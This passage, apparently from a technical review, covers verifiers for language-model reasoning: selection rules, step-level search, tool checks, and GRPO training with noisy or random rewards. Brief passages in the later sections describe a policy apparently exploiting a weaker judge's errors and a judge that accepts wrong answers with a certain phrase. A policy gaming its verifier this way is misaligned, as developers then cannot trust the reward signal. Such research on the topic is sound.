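In the example, β = 0.2 gives λ = 0.406. The correct solutions get a weight of 1.97, the ordinary wrong ones get 0, and the overrated ones get 2.92. The algorithm then returns a correct solution 98.5% of the time. No solution can become more than about three times as likely, so the overrated ones remain rare in the output even when thousands of samples are drawn.

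The result depends on β. At 0.4 the algorithm gives the scores too little weight and returns a correct solution 74.6% of the time. At 0.01 it gives them more weight and succeeds 89.6% of the time, and at 0.0005 it returns only overrated solutions. The best β depends on ε and *C*, which a developer rarely knows for a given prompt. The guarantee also assumes that ε is small on the policy's own outputs, so it provides little assurance about a verifier that was accurate on another model's answers. For a fixed β, extra samples can still lower accuracy, but not below the guaranteed level.

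With a well-chosen *N*, best-of-N comes close to the same guarantee if the better policy does not make any single output much more likely than *C* implies. A policy that drops the wrong answers meets this condition, because it raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, the pessimistic method's main advantage may therefore be that a developer can increase *N* safely. In an experiment on GSM8K with an open reward model, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell for several policies as *N* increased, while the pessimistic method's accuracy rose and levelled off.

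The usual alternative is to penalize KL divergence, which multiplies each output's probability by an exponential function of its score. An exponential function gives the highest scores far more influence than a linear function does, and Huang, Block and colleagues note that this method can fall short of the optimal guarantee no matter how strong the penalty is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found something similar in reinforcement learning, where a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score.

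### Votes and verifiers at equal cost

Montgomery and colleagues compared the selection rules using their small discriminative verifier and 32 solutions per problem from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They also tested *pessimistic verification*, which averages the scores of the solutions that share an answer and subtracts α·ln *N*/(*n* + 1), where *N* is the total number of solutions and *n* is the number that share the answer. The penalty is larger for answers that fewer solutions share. At α = 0 the rule uses only the average score, and at very high α it becomes a majority vote. In the example with five solutions, the rule narrowly selects B at their setting of α = 0.5 (0.357 against 0.349) and selects A at any value above 0.56.

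| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Score-weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Using the verifier's scores alone did worse than majority voting on all three mathematics benchmarks, but combining the scores with the vote beat majority voting on all four benchmarks. The gains were small, between 0.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points, and the published margins of error cover only the random choice of solutions and leave out the choice of problems. The consistent gain across four benchmarks is therefore better evidence that combining them helps than any single difference.

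Montgomery and colleagues then compared these hybrid rules with the generative verifier Heimdall on AIME 2025, also using Heimdall's scores in a pessimistic vote. At equal compute, the hybrids scored 6.1 points higher with 5 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per problem and 2.5 points higher with twice as many. Beyond about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, slightly more than it takes to write 32 solutions, the generative verifier could do better. By then, writing more solutions added little, and the remaining compute was better used to check the existing ones more closely.

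The small verifier's largest advantage in the study, 15.3 points, comes from a comparison by running time at 13.8 minutes per problem. At 15.7 minutes the advantage was 2.8 points, so the larger figure reflects how few solutions the slower method had produced by 13.8 minutes. The small verifier does better at low budgets, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the point of comparison.

A verifier can also learn to compare solutions instead of scoring each one separately. The Multi-Sequence Verifier by Kim and colleagues takes the policy's internal representations of all the sampled answers and estimates the probability that each is correct. It can use agreement between answers, as voting does, along with information that vote counts discard. To isolate the effect of comparing solutions, the researchers trained a version with the same design that processes one solution at a time.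 The full version improved best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics by up to 6% over strong baselines. It processed 16 answers in 0.006 seconds, while a language model prompted to choose among them took about 130 seconds.

That speed lets the system check answers while the policy is still writing. Whenever a solution reaches a word such as "Wait", the system prompts the policy for a provisional answer and scores it, and it stops all generation once a score passes a threshold. Kim and colleagues report the same peak accuracy as the baselines in less than half the time. The policy in these tests had only 1.5 billion weights, and the verifier needs access to the policy's internals, which users of most commercial models do not have. Early stopping also gives the verifier many chances to overrate a provisional answer, and the search ends the first time an overrated answer passes the threshold.

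Mukherjee and colleagues show how verifier errors limit the benefit of moving away from the policy. They use the same *C* to limit how far a method may depart from it. With a perfect verifier, an ideal method could reach a success rate of *p* + √(*p*(1 − *p*)(*C* − 1)), up to 100%. For *p* = 0.02, this is 16% at *C* = 2 and 100% at *C* = 50. With the imperfect verifier from the hard problem, their procedure reaches 6.9% at *C* = 2. It reaches the 15.5% ceiling at *C* = 8.6, where it returns only answers the verifier accepted. Raising *C* further brings no gain, because the remaining errors are all false positives.

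The researchers' results with Qwen3 models closely followed the predicted curves. The procedure requires the rate at which the verifier accepts outputs. The results changed when the researchers deliberately supplied wrong values, so a developer would have to estimate this rate first.

### Scoring unfinished solutions

Ranking complete solutions spends as much computation on a solution that goes wrong in its first line as on a correct one. *Beam search* is meant to avoid this. The policy writes several possible first steps, a process reward model scores them, and the system keeps the best few. The policy then writes several continuations of each, and the system scores and prunes these in the same way, repeating the cycle until the solutions are complete. *Tree search* also stores the steps it has set aside, so it can go back to them if the paths it kept start to score badly.

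Suppose a problem says that Beth shares four batches of two dozen cookies equally among 16 people and asks how many each person gets. One solution might begin, "Each batch gives every person 24/16 = 1.5 cookies." This step is correct and leads to the right answer, 4 × 1.5 = 6, but few solutions start this way, and the process reward model might give it only 0.4. Another solution begins, "Four batches of 12 make 48 cookies," and scores 0.7. If the system keeps only one path, it continues the second, and correct arithmetic from there leads to 3. Later scores cannot correct the mistake because the system has discarded the first solution. If the system had let both solutions finish, the verifier could have judged the first one as a whole.

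Such losses add up over long solutions. If the system wrongly discards a correct path at 5% of steps, independently each time, the path has a 77% chance of surviving 5 steps and a 36% chance of surviving 20. With four correct paths and independent errors, the chance that at least one survives 20 steps would rise to 83%. But paths in a beam usually share their opening steps, so their errors are not independent.

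A false acceptance at an early step uses computation and may displace a better path, but a later check can still reject the wrong one. A false rejection can make success impossible in beam search, though in resampling it may only require another draw. This is a reason to prune leniently in the first steps of beam search, when the verifier has the least information.

Step-level search also applies much stronger selection than best-of-N for the same number of scores. Suppose the system samples eight possible next steps, keeps the best, and repeats this 20 times, scoring 160 steps in total. Each choice can make a step up to eight times as likely as under the policy, so the whole solution can become up to 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, times as likely. Ranking 160 complete solutions can make a solution at most 160 times as likely. The bound on KL divergence is 24 for the search and 4 for the ranking. Search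 can therefore find correct solutions that the policy would almost never write, but it can just as easily find solutions that the verifier overrates.

*Value-guided decoding* applies the same idea to single tokens. A value model estimates the probability that the text so far will lead to a good result, and the system multiplies each possible next token's probability by the value of the text with that token added. Suppose the policy is about to write the number of cookies in a batch and gives "24" a probability of 0.4 and "12" a probability of 0.6. If the value model estimates a 90% chance of success after "24" and 5% after "12", the products are 0.36 and 0.03. Rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the probability of "24" to 92%.

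If the value estimates were exact at every token, this method would produce only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the policy produces them. Errors in the estimates weaken it. If the value model wrongly assigns 50% to "12", the probability of "24" is only 55%. An underrated token becomes less likely but stays possible unless its estimated value is zero, whereas pruning would rule it out. The drawback is the compute needed to evaluate many possible tokens at every position.

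### Tools, self-checks and revision

Language models, especially small ones, are unreliable at checking arithmetic. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) found that a Llama model with 1 billion weights became much worse at checking a calculation as the number of three-digit terms grew, but did much better when it could write and run code. The T1 method turns the calculations in a finished solution into code, runs it, and discards the solution if the results differ from those in the solution. A reward model then scores the remaining solutions. T1 can therefore catch an error in an intermediate calculation, but only after the policy has finished writing.

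With T1 and up to 64 solutions per problem, the 1-billion-parameter model beat a single answer from an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH. Adding the tool to a 1-billion-parameter generative verifier helped more than replacing that verifier with one eight times as large. The tool required only about 610 extra tokens of code per solution, compared with 4,430 for the verifier's reasoning.

But accuracy fell on geometry and on the hardest level of problems. A filter that removed nothing would have left accuracy unchanged, so T1's filter was probably discarding correct solutions to those problems. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that T1 cannot recover a correct solution once the tool has rejected it. They prove that a better filter improves best-of-N, but they assume that it rejects more wrong solutions without rejecting more correct ones.

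*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) uses a prompted language model as the verifier. The model first checks that a solution is complete and consistent, then tests the result with its choice of a Python interpreter, a logic solver or a search engine. The system samples answers until the verifier accepts one, and takes a majority vote if it reaches the sampling limit. With GPT-4o as both policy and verifier, accuracy on MATH rose from 69.4% to 74.0%, using an average of 1.5 answers per problem. A majority vote over ten answers scored slightly lower, at 73.5%.

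VerifiAgent does not always beat majority voting in the paper's own results, although the paper states that it does. When GPT-4o checked answers from the stronger o3-mini, accuracy on MATH was 88.3%, compared with 91.1% for majority voting. With o1-mini as the verifier, accuracy was 91.4%. VerifiAgent solves each problem itself with its tools before comparing results, so part of the gain from a strong verifier may come from having a second, better solver.

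VerifiAgent can also explain why it rejected a solution and suggest a correction, which the policy can use to revise its answer. Han and colleagues report that this feedback further improves accuracy. Revision helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. Suppose a policy is right 70% of the time and its verifier rejects half of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. If revision fixes 30% of the rejected wrong answers and spoils 20% of the rejected correct ones, accuracy rises to 73.1%. If the verifier rejects 40% of the correct answers instead of 10%, accuracy falls to 68.9%.

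Some developers train the policy to check its own work. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents RISE, a method in which a model solves mathematics problems during reinforcement learning and then predicts the score of its own solutions. A rule-based checker supplies the reward for both tasks. The model can revise only within a solution, when it writes something like "to verify" and recalculates. At answer time, the model's scores for its own solutions serve as weights in a vote.

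For the version with 7 billion weights, these self-checks averaged 69.2% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 46.6% for the same model trained only to solve problems. But giving every solution in a benchmark the same verdict, whichever was right more often there, would have averaged slightly more, 69.4%. On AIME, for example, the model solved 12.5% of the problems, so calling every solution wrong would have been right 87.5% of the time, if every solution contained an answer in the required format.

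The effect on final answers is better evidence that the self-checks are informative. With four solutions per problem, weighting the vote by the model's own scores raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 0.2 for the 3-billion-parameter one. The training raised the larger model's average single-attempt accuracy only slightly, from 41.7% to 42.9%.

### Constraints on form

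Some checks during generation are never wrong about what they test. In *grammar-constrained decoding*, a program uses the text so far to work out which tokens could come next under a formal grammar, such as the rules of JSON, a common data format. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, and the policy chooses among the rest. If generation finishes before the length limit, the output is certain to fit the grammar.

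The guarantee covers only the form of the output, so in the cookie problem `{"cookies_each": 3}` is as valid as `{"cookies_each": 6}`. A badly designed grammar can also exclude correct content. If it allows only whole numbers, the policy cannot answer 1/2, and if it requires the number immediately, the policy cannot work out the answer first.

Even a well-designed grammar can change which valid outputs a policy tends to produce. Suppose a policy starts with token X 90% of the time and token Y 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after X are valid, while all of its continuations after Y are. Without constraints, 92% of the policy's valid outputs start with Y. Because the grammar allows both tokens, a constrained system still starts with X 90% of the time and then forces the policy into a continuation it would rarely produce. Value-guided decoding would favour Y because it accounts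 for how likely each continuation is to succeed, whereas the grammar determines only whether a valid continuation exists.

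## Training with a verifier that errs at random

When a verifier's verdicts serve as rewards, some of its errors move the policy in the wrong direction. If the errors are *random*, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, the correct verdicts can still outweigh them. A simplified model of GRPO predicts that the policy will improve as long as the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, which is the same as having a positive Youden's J. Experiments broadly agree, but random errors reduce accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points, and J alone does not explain the difference.

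### One update with eight answers

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem, two of them correct, and the verifier makes no errors. GRPO then takes four steps.

1. The verifier gives the two correct solutions a reward of 1 and the six wrong ones a reward of 0.
2. The algorithm subtracts the mean reward, 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for each correct solution and −0.25 for each wrong one.
3. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.433. The advantages are therefore +1.73 and −0.58.
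4. It changes the weights to make solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A larger advantage has a larger effect.

A single error changes the advantages of all eight solutions, because it changes the mean and the standard deviation.

| Verdicts | Two correct solutions | Six wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | +1.73 each | −0.58 each |
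| One false positive | +1.29 each | +1.29 for one, −0.77 for five |
| One false negative | +2.65 for one, −0.38 for the other | −0.38 each |

After the false positive, the update raises the probability of a wrong solution as strongly as that of the two correct ones. After the false negative, it lowers the probability of a correct solution as strongly as that of the wrong ones, but gives the other correct solution a larger boost than it would get without the error. The correct solutions still have a higher average advantage than the wrong ones in both cases, but the gap shrinks from 2.31 without errors to 1.72 with the false positive and 1.51 with the false negative.

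Errors can also produce an update where there should be none. If all eight solutions are wrong, accurate verdicts give every solution an advantage of zero, but one false positive would give a wrong solution an advantage of +2.65.

### Why the gap depends on J

Rad and colleagues derive a general formula for this gap. Let *p* be the probability that the policy answers correctly and *a* the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, as in the resampling formula. The mean reward is then *a*, and its standard deviation is σ = √(*a*(1 − *a*)). A correct answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so their average advantages are

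correct: (TPR − *a*)/σ

wrong: (FPR − *a*)/σ

Subtracting the second from the first removes *a* and leaves

average gap = (TPR − FPR)/σ = J/σ

For example, in the group with one false positive, the verifier accepted both correct solutions and one of the six wrong ones, so J is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Dividing J by the standard deviation of 0.484 gives the gap of 1.72.

To find out how this gap changes the policy, Rad and colleagues first treat the policy as having only two outcomes, correct and wrong. Training adjusts one number, the log-odds of a correct answer. The average push on the log-odds is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) times the gap. A small change in the log-odds in turn changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. The two factors combine to give

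change in *p* per step ∝ (J/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

For any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning.

- If J is positive, *p* rises towards 1.
- If J is zero, *p* has no systematic tendency to move, although chance differences between groups can still shift it.
- If J is negative, *p* falls towards 0.

In this model, training with a verifier whose J is 0.3 eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect one. Random errors slow training but do not change the final accuracy, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5 as it does with a perfect verifier.

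The actual delay also depends on σ. Suppose both error rates are 25%, so J is 0.5. On a problem with *p* = 0.5, the gap is half its error-free size. On a hard problem with *p* = 0.02, it is 16% of its error-free size, because false positives greatly increase the spread of the rewards. These figures assume a very large group. For groups of eight, an exact calculation gives 39% instead of 16% on the hard problem. In a group that small, the standard deviation cannot fall below 0.33 unless all the rewards are equal, so accurate verdicts never produce the large advantages that the formula predicts for hard problems.

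### What the model assumes

The model relies on some of the samples being correct. If *p* is zero, the verifier has no correct answers to reward, and *p* stays at zero. Even at *p* = 0.02, 85% of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer, so most of what the policy learns from that problem comes from a few groups.

The error rates may change over time, but at any moment every correct answer must have the same chance of being rejected, and every wrong answer the same chance of being accepted. This excludes a judge that accepts wrong answers containing a certain phrase, which the policy could learn to write. The model also treats each problem separately and assumes small updates. In a real policy, the same weights produce the answers to every problem, so a verifier error on one problem can affect the answers to others.

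Rad and colleagues extend the model to policies that can reach right or wrong answers in several ways. The sign of J still determines whether correct answers become more common. When J is positive, training also concentrates the policy on the correct method that was most common at the start, while the remaining wrong answers spread over more kinds of mistake. A policy that started with three correct methods could therefore end up using only one, even with a perfect verifier.

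### Random errors in programming tasks

To test the predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, generating eight programs per problem. They ran the unit tests and then flipped individual verdicts at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, enough to go through the problems twice. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems, of which the model solved about 12.8% before training.

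| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The policy improved in every setting with a positive J and hardly changed when J was zero. These results support the predicted directions, but they do not show that the noisy runs would eventually reach 20.8%. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that two passes through the data are not enough to settle this.

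The collapse at a J of −0.1 was much faster than would be expected from the model, since training at a J of 0.7 gained only 5.8 points in the same number of steps. This may be because the policy wrote longer programs as it got worse. The training software gives no reward to a program that exceeds the length limit, even if it would have been correct, and these extra false negatives could have pushed J further below zero.

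The two settings with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives, although the difference is only 1.4 points, or about eight problems. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to their result for the end of training, where the share of wrong answers falls as 1/*t*² over time *t* if there are no false negatives, but only as 1/*t* if there are some. That result would favour the verifier that makes only false positives, but that verifier did worse.

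The start of training offers a better explanation. If the policy is right 13% of the time, a false-positive rate of 70% makes 61% of all verdicts wrong, whereas a false-negative rate of 70% makes only 9% wrong. An exact calculation for groups of eight gives an average gap of 0.60 with only false positives and 0.75 with only false negatives. The two gaps are equal when the policy is right half the time (*p* = 0.5), and on easier problems false positives do less damage than false negatives. So at equal J, false positives should do more harm than false negatives mainly on problems the policy usually gets wrong.

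### Flipping the verdicts of a whole group

Errors can also affect every answer in a group at once. Plesner and colleagues studied this on MBPP, where each problem has three unit tests and the reward is the share of tests a program passes. Qwen3 8B wrote 16 programs per problem. Each time a problem came up, the researchers either reversed every test result for all 16 programs, with a fixed probability, or left them all unchanged. They then measured the trained policy with the real tests on 90 other problems.

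| Groups flipped | Runs | Average reward late in training | Difference from no flips, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

The average stayed within one point of the average for training without flips at every tested flip rate up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The intervals include larger losses, and they reflect only variation between training runs, not the choice of the 90 problems. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Plesner and colleagues make narrower claims than in the April abstract and state that these averages do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

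The policy can tolerate many of these flips because of how GRPO computes advantages. In the group of eight, flipping every verdict gives the six wrong solutions a reward of 1 and the two correct ones a reward of 0. The mean becomes 0.75 and the standard deviation stays at 0.433, so the advantages keep their sizes and change sign, to −1.73 for correct solutions and +0.58 for wrong ones. If this happens with probability *f*, the average advantages are

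(1 − *f*) × (original advantage) + *f* × (−original advantage) = (1 − 2*f*) × (original advantage)

With 20% of groups flipped, a correct solution's advantage averages +1.04 and a wrong one's averages −0.35. The average update therefore keeps its original direction but shrinks to 60% of its original size. At 50%, the average update is zero, and above 50% its direction reverses.

Individual updates can still be badly wrong, so the policy needs enough updates for the errors to average out. Qwen3 8B trained on each of its 374 problems about 33 times before the final measurement, while Rad and colleagues' policy trained on each of its problems only twice.

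The calculation also leaves out details of the training. Answers without a code block received a penalty of −0.25 that the researchers never flipped, so the policy could learn to write a code block even at a 50% flip rate. In the runs at that rate, its highest reward averaged 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training, but its average late in training was only 0.355, with large differences between runs. Some of the improvement at lower flip rates may also reflect better formatting or shorter answers that fit the length limit.

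### Flipping individual verdicts

Flipping 10% of individual programs' results did more harm than flipping 10% of whole groups. Qwen3 8B's highest average reward was 0.864 with individual program flips, 0.891 with whole-group flips, and 0.900 with no flips. When Plesner and colleagues flipped individual test results independently, it was 0.854. GLM4 9B, a model from another family, also did better with whole-group flips than with either kind of individual flip, but most of these settings had only one or two runs.

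Problems that the policy always solves offer a likely explanation. If all 16 programs are correct, flipping the whole group gives them all a reward of 0, so every advantage is still zero. If each program instead has a 10% chance of a flipped result, at least one is marked as failing 81% of the time. When exactly one is, it gets an advantage of −3.87, and the update discourages a correct program. Over many groups, these updates cancel out on average, but they make training more erratic. They also become more common as the policy improves and more groups are entirely correct.

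Real verifiers' errors probably fall between these two cases. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker's failures were correlated at 0.53 within groups of eight answers, although the difficulty of the problems may explain some of this. A shared error also does not always reverse a group's verdicts. If a test requires a function name that the task description omits, correct programs fail along with wrong ones, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Unlike the errors in the experiments, this fault recurs whenever the problem comes up, so further training cannot average it out.

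Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but these runs cannot show whether false positives or false negatives are worse, because the researchers applied each type of error to the whole group. If only false negatives occurred, every program in the group failed, and if only false positives occurred, every program passed. Either way, all the advantages were zero. If both occurred, all the verdicts were reversed. With rates of 5% and 30%, 66.5% of groups kept their advantages, 32% lost them and 1.5% had them reversed, whichever error had the higher rate. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advice to put precision first, but its revised version does not support that preference.

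Precision may also explain the difference between the two runs with language models as judges, in which the policy peaked at 0.871 with the larger judge and 0.704 with the smaller one. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs they saw, so frequent false negatives cannot explain the weaker result, but the smaller judge had lower precision. The rewards it gave kept rising while the policy's results on the real tests fell from 0.704 to 0.652. This is consistent with the policy learning to exploit the judge's errors, and if so, the errors were not random. The runs do not isolate the effect of precision, because precision also depends on how often the policy is right, and each judge graded a different policy.

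### When random errors lower the final accuracy

Rad and colleagues' prediction of full recovery applies to training without a KL penalty for departing from the starting policy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with such a penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, as long as J is positive. If β is the weight of the penalty and the starting policy is correct with probability *p*₀, the final accuracy satisfies

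*p*/(1 − *p*) = *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) × exp(J/(βσ))

The left side is the final odds of a correct answer, and *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) is the starting odds. Training multiplies the starting odds by an exponential factor that grows with J and shrinks as the penalty gets heavier. When J is positive, the factor is above 1, so the policy still ends up more accurate than it began. But a noisy verifier weakens the reward's effect, so the reward and the penalty balance at a lower accuracy.

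The loss in accuracy can be large or negligible, depending on β. Suppose the starting policy is right 25% of the time and the verifier has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. With a heavy penalty of β = 1.5, training settles at 56% accuracy with a perfect verifier and 49% with the noisy one. With β = 0.5, it settles at nearly 100% and 98%, respectively. The proof therefore shows that longer training cannot recover the whole loss, but not that the loss is large enough to matter in practice.

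This is consistent with the results of Rad and colleagues, who also find that a KL penalty makes training settle at an intermediate accuracy. In their version, too, that accuracy is above the starting accuracy if J is positive and below it if J is negative. When the verifier is misleading, the penalty can prevent a complete collapse, but it cannot make the verdicts informative.

Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, randomly flipping individual verdicts lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. The runs used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, but not *clipping*, a standard part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of samples can change the policy. In Plesner and colleagues' runs, for example, clipping stopped an answer with a positive advantage from contributing to the update for any token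 whose probability had already risen by 28%.

In a short test with noisy rewards, restoring clipping raised accuracy by about 6 points. This gain is sizeable given that, in Rad and colleagues' analysis, clipping barely matters when updates are small. It matters more when the policy takes several steps on the same samples, because it then limits how much a false positive can promote a wrong answer. Plesner and colleagues show that, with whole-group flips, the average clipped objective also contains a term that discourages changes beyond the clipping limits. Part of the accuracy loss in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments may therefore come from the training setup, and a developer who uses clipping may see a smaller loss.

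### Why the same J can lead to different results

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a high tolerance for reward errors in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and flipped 40% of the rewards, which gives a J of 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, the flips applied to whole questions, and accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each answer's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average.

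To compare the studies, one can divide the improvement with noisy rewards by the improvement with clean ones.

| Policy and task | Random errors | J | Share of the clean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Individual verdicts, both kinds | 0.7 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Individual verdicts, false negatives only | 0.3 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Individual verdicts, false positives only | 0.3 | 23% |
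| Qwen3 8B, MBPP | Individual programs, 10% flipped | 0.8 | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B, MBPP | Whole groups, 40% flipped | 0.2 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Whole questions, 40% flipped | 0.2 | 95% |

If J determined the outcome, the last two rows would have the lowest shares. They do not, partly because these policies had more to gain from learning easy things. In the study by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks before training, so a starting score of 4.8% on MATH problems suggests that many answers failed for reasons other than the mathematics, such as their format. A policy can learn a format from any problem, so verifier errors on some problems matter less when thousands of others reward the same format. Improving at difficult programming tasks may require learning more varied skills, with fewer examples of each.

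The measured effect of verifier noise also depends on the length of training. A policy that learns more slowly from a noisy verifier can catch up with one trained with a perfect verifier if the run continues until both have nearly stopped improving. If training stops while accuracy is still rising, the slower learning leaves the policy with lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues measured their policy after only two passes through the problems, so their lower shares may partly reflect unfinished training.

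Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues' policy learned nothing when half the rewards were flipped. This fits the prediction for a J of zero and suggests that the policy's improvement with 40% of rewards flipped depended on the correct verdicts. The check is useful because some Qwen models improve in other setups even when the rewards carry no information about correctness.

Tolerance also differs between models. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards flipped, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. On MBPP, by contrast, Plesner and colleagues found that the same model's highest reward stayed between 0.643 and 0.678 at the whole-group flip rates they tested, compared with 0.658 without flips. They ran each noisy setting once. Even with accurate rewards, though, the model's average fell from its peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training.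 A policy already prone to getting worse may need fewer verifier errors to collapse. The simplified model cannot capture this because J is the only thing in it that affects the direction of learning.

The effect of noise also depends on how success is measured. With 40% of groups flipped, Qwen3 8B's single-attempt solve rate on MBPP peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% without flips. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts was 89.4% in both cases. These figures come from two runs per setting, but they suggest that the policy could still find the solutions after training on noisy rewards, though it was less likely to do so on the first try.

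## Why random rewards sometimes raise scores

If a coin toss decides the reward, correct and wrong answers are rewarded equally often. Youden's J is then zero, and the simplified model of GRPO predicts no systematic progress. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers have attributed the effect to clipping that amplifies the model's existing tendencies, to the model's memorisation of benchmark problems, and to the strength of the starting model. Each explanation fits only some of the evidence.

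### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and changed only the reward rule.

| Reward | An output earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
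| Incorrect label | its answer matches a majority answer that the researchers had classed as wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards given with probability 0.001, 0.3 or 0.7 produced similar gains, though at different speeds. A probability of zero left the model unchanged.

Most of these gains did not carry over to other models. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random and incorrect rewards, and OLMo gained significantly only from correct rewards. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the researchers claim clear improvements only from the non-random rewards. The large effect of random rewards was therefore mostly limited to Qwen2.5-Math, a family specialised in mathematics.

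### Clipping and existing habits

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the spurious rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% or more. Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a useful habit without teaching the model anything new.

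Writing code more often can account for only part of the gain. The reported shares imply a starting accuracy of 49.4%. If the share of answers with code rose to 90% and accuracy with and without code stayed the same, overall accuracy would reach 57.6%, a gain of 8.2 points. Even if every answer contained code, the gain would be 11.5 points. The remaining 10 points or so must come from higher accuracy within each group.

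Shao and colleagues hypothesized in 2025 that clipping could explain how random rewards strengthen a habit, and their February 2026 revision presents it as the explanation. Suppose clipping takes effect when a token's probability moves more than 20% from its original value. Within that range, random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so the pushes cancel on average. Above it, clipping blocks the upward pushes but not the downward ones, so the probability tends to fall back. Below it, clipping blocks only the downward pushes, so the probability tends to recover. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85, which can never reach the upper limit because 1.2 × 0.85 is 1.02 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping can therefore help this token recover but never holds it back, which favours whatever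 the policy already does most.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested the clipping explanation by training the same model on random rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy on MATH-500 often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. The researchers also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs. With random rewards, the ordinary part averages to zero, while a small correction in a constant direction can add up over many updates.

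The runs are also evidence against a related explanation, that random rewards help by concentrating the policy's probability on fewer outputs, which lowers its *entropy*. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in both cases. Chen and colleagues' results show that gains can occur without clipping, but clipping may still contribute in some setups, since they used a different training prompt from Shao and colleagues.

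### Memorised benchmark problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during its original training. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often each model wrote the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed by Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen's gain from random rewards, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 21.4 |
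| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | between −0.4 and 4.5 |

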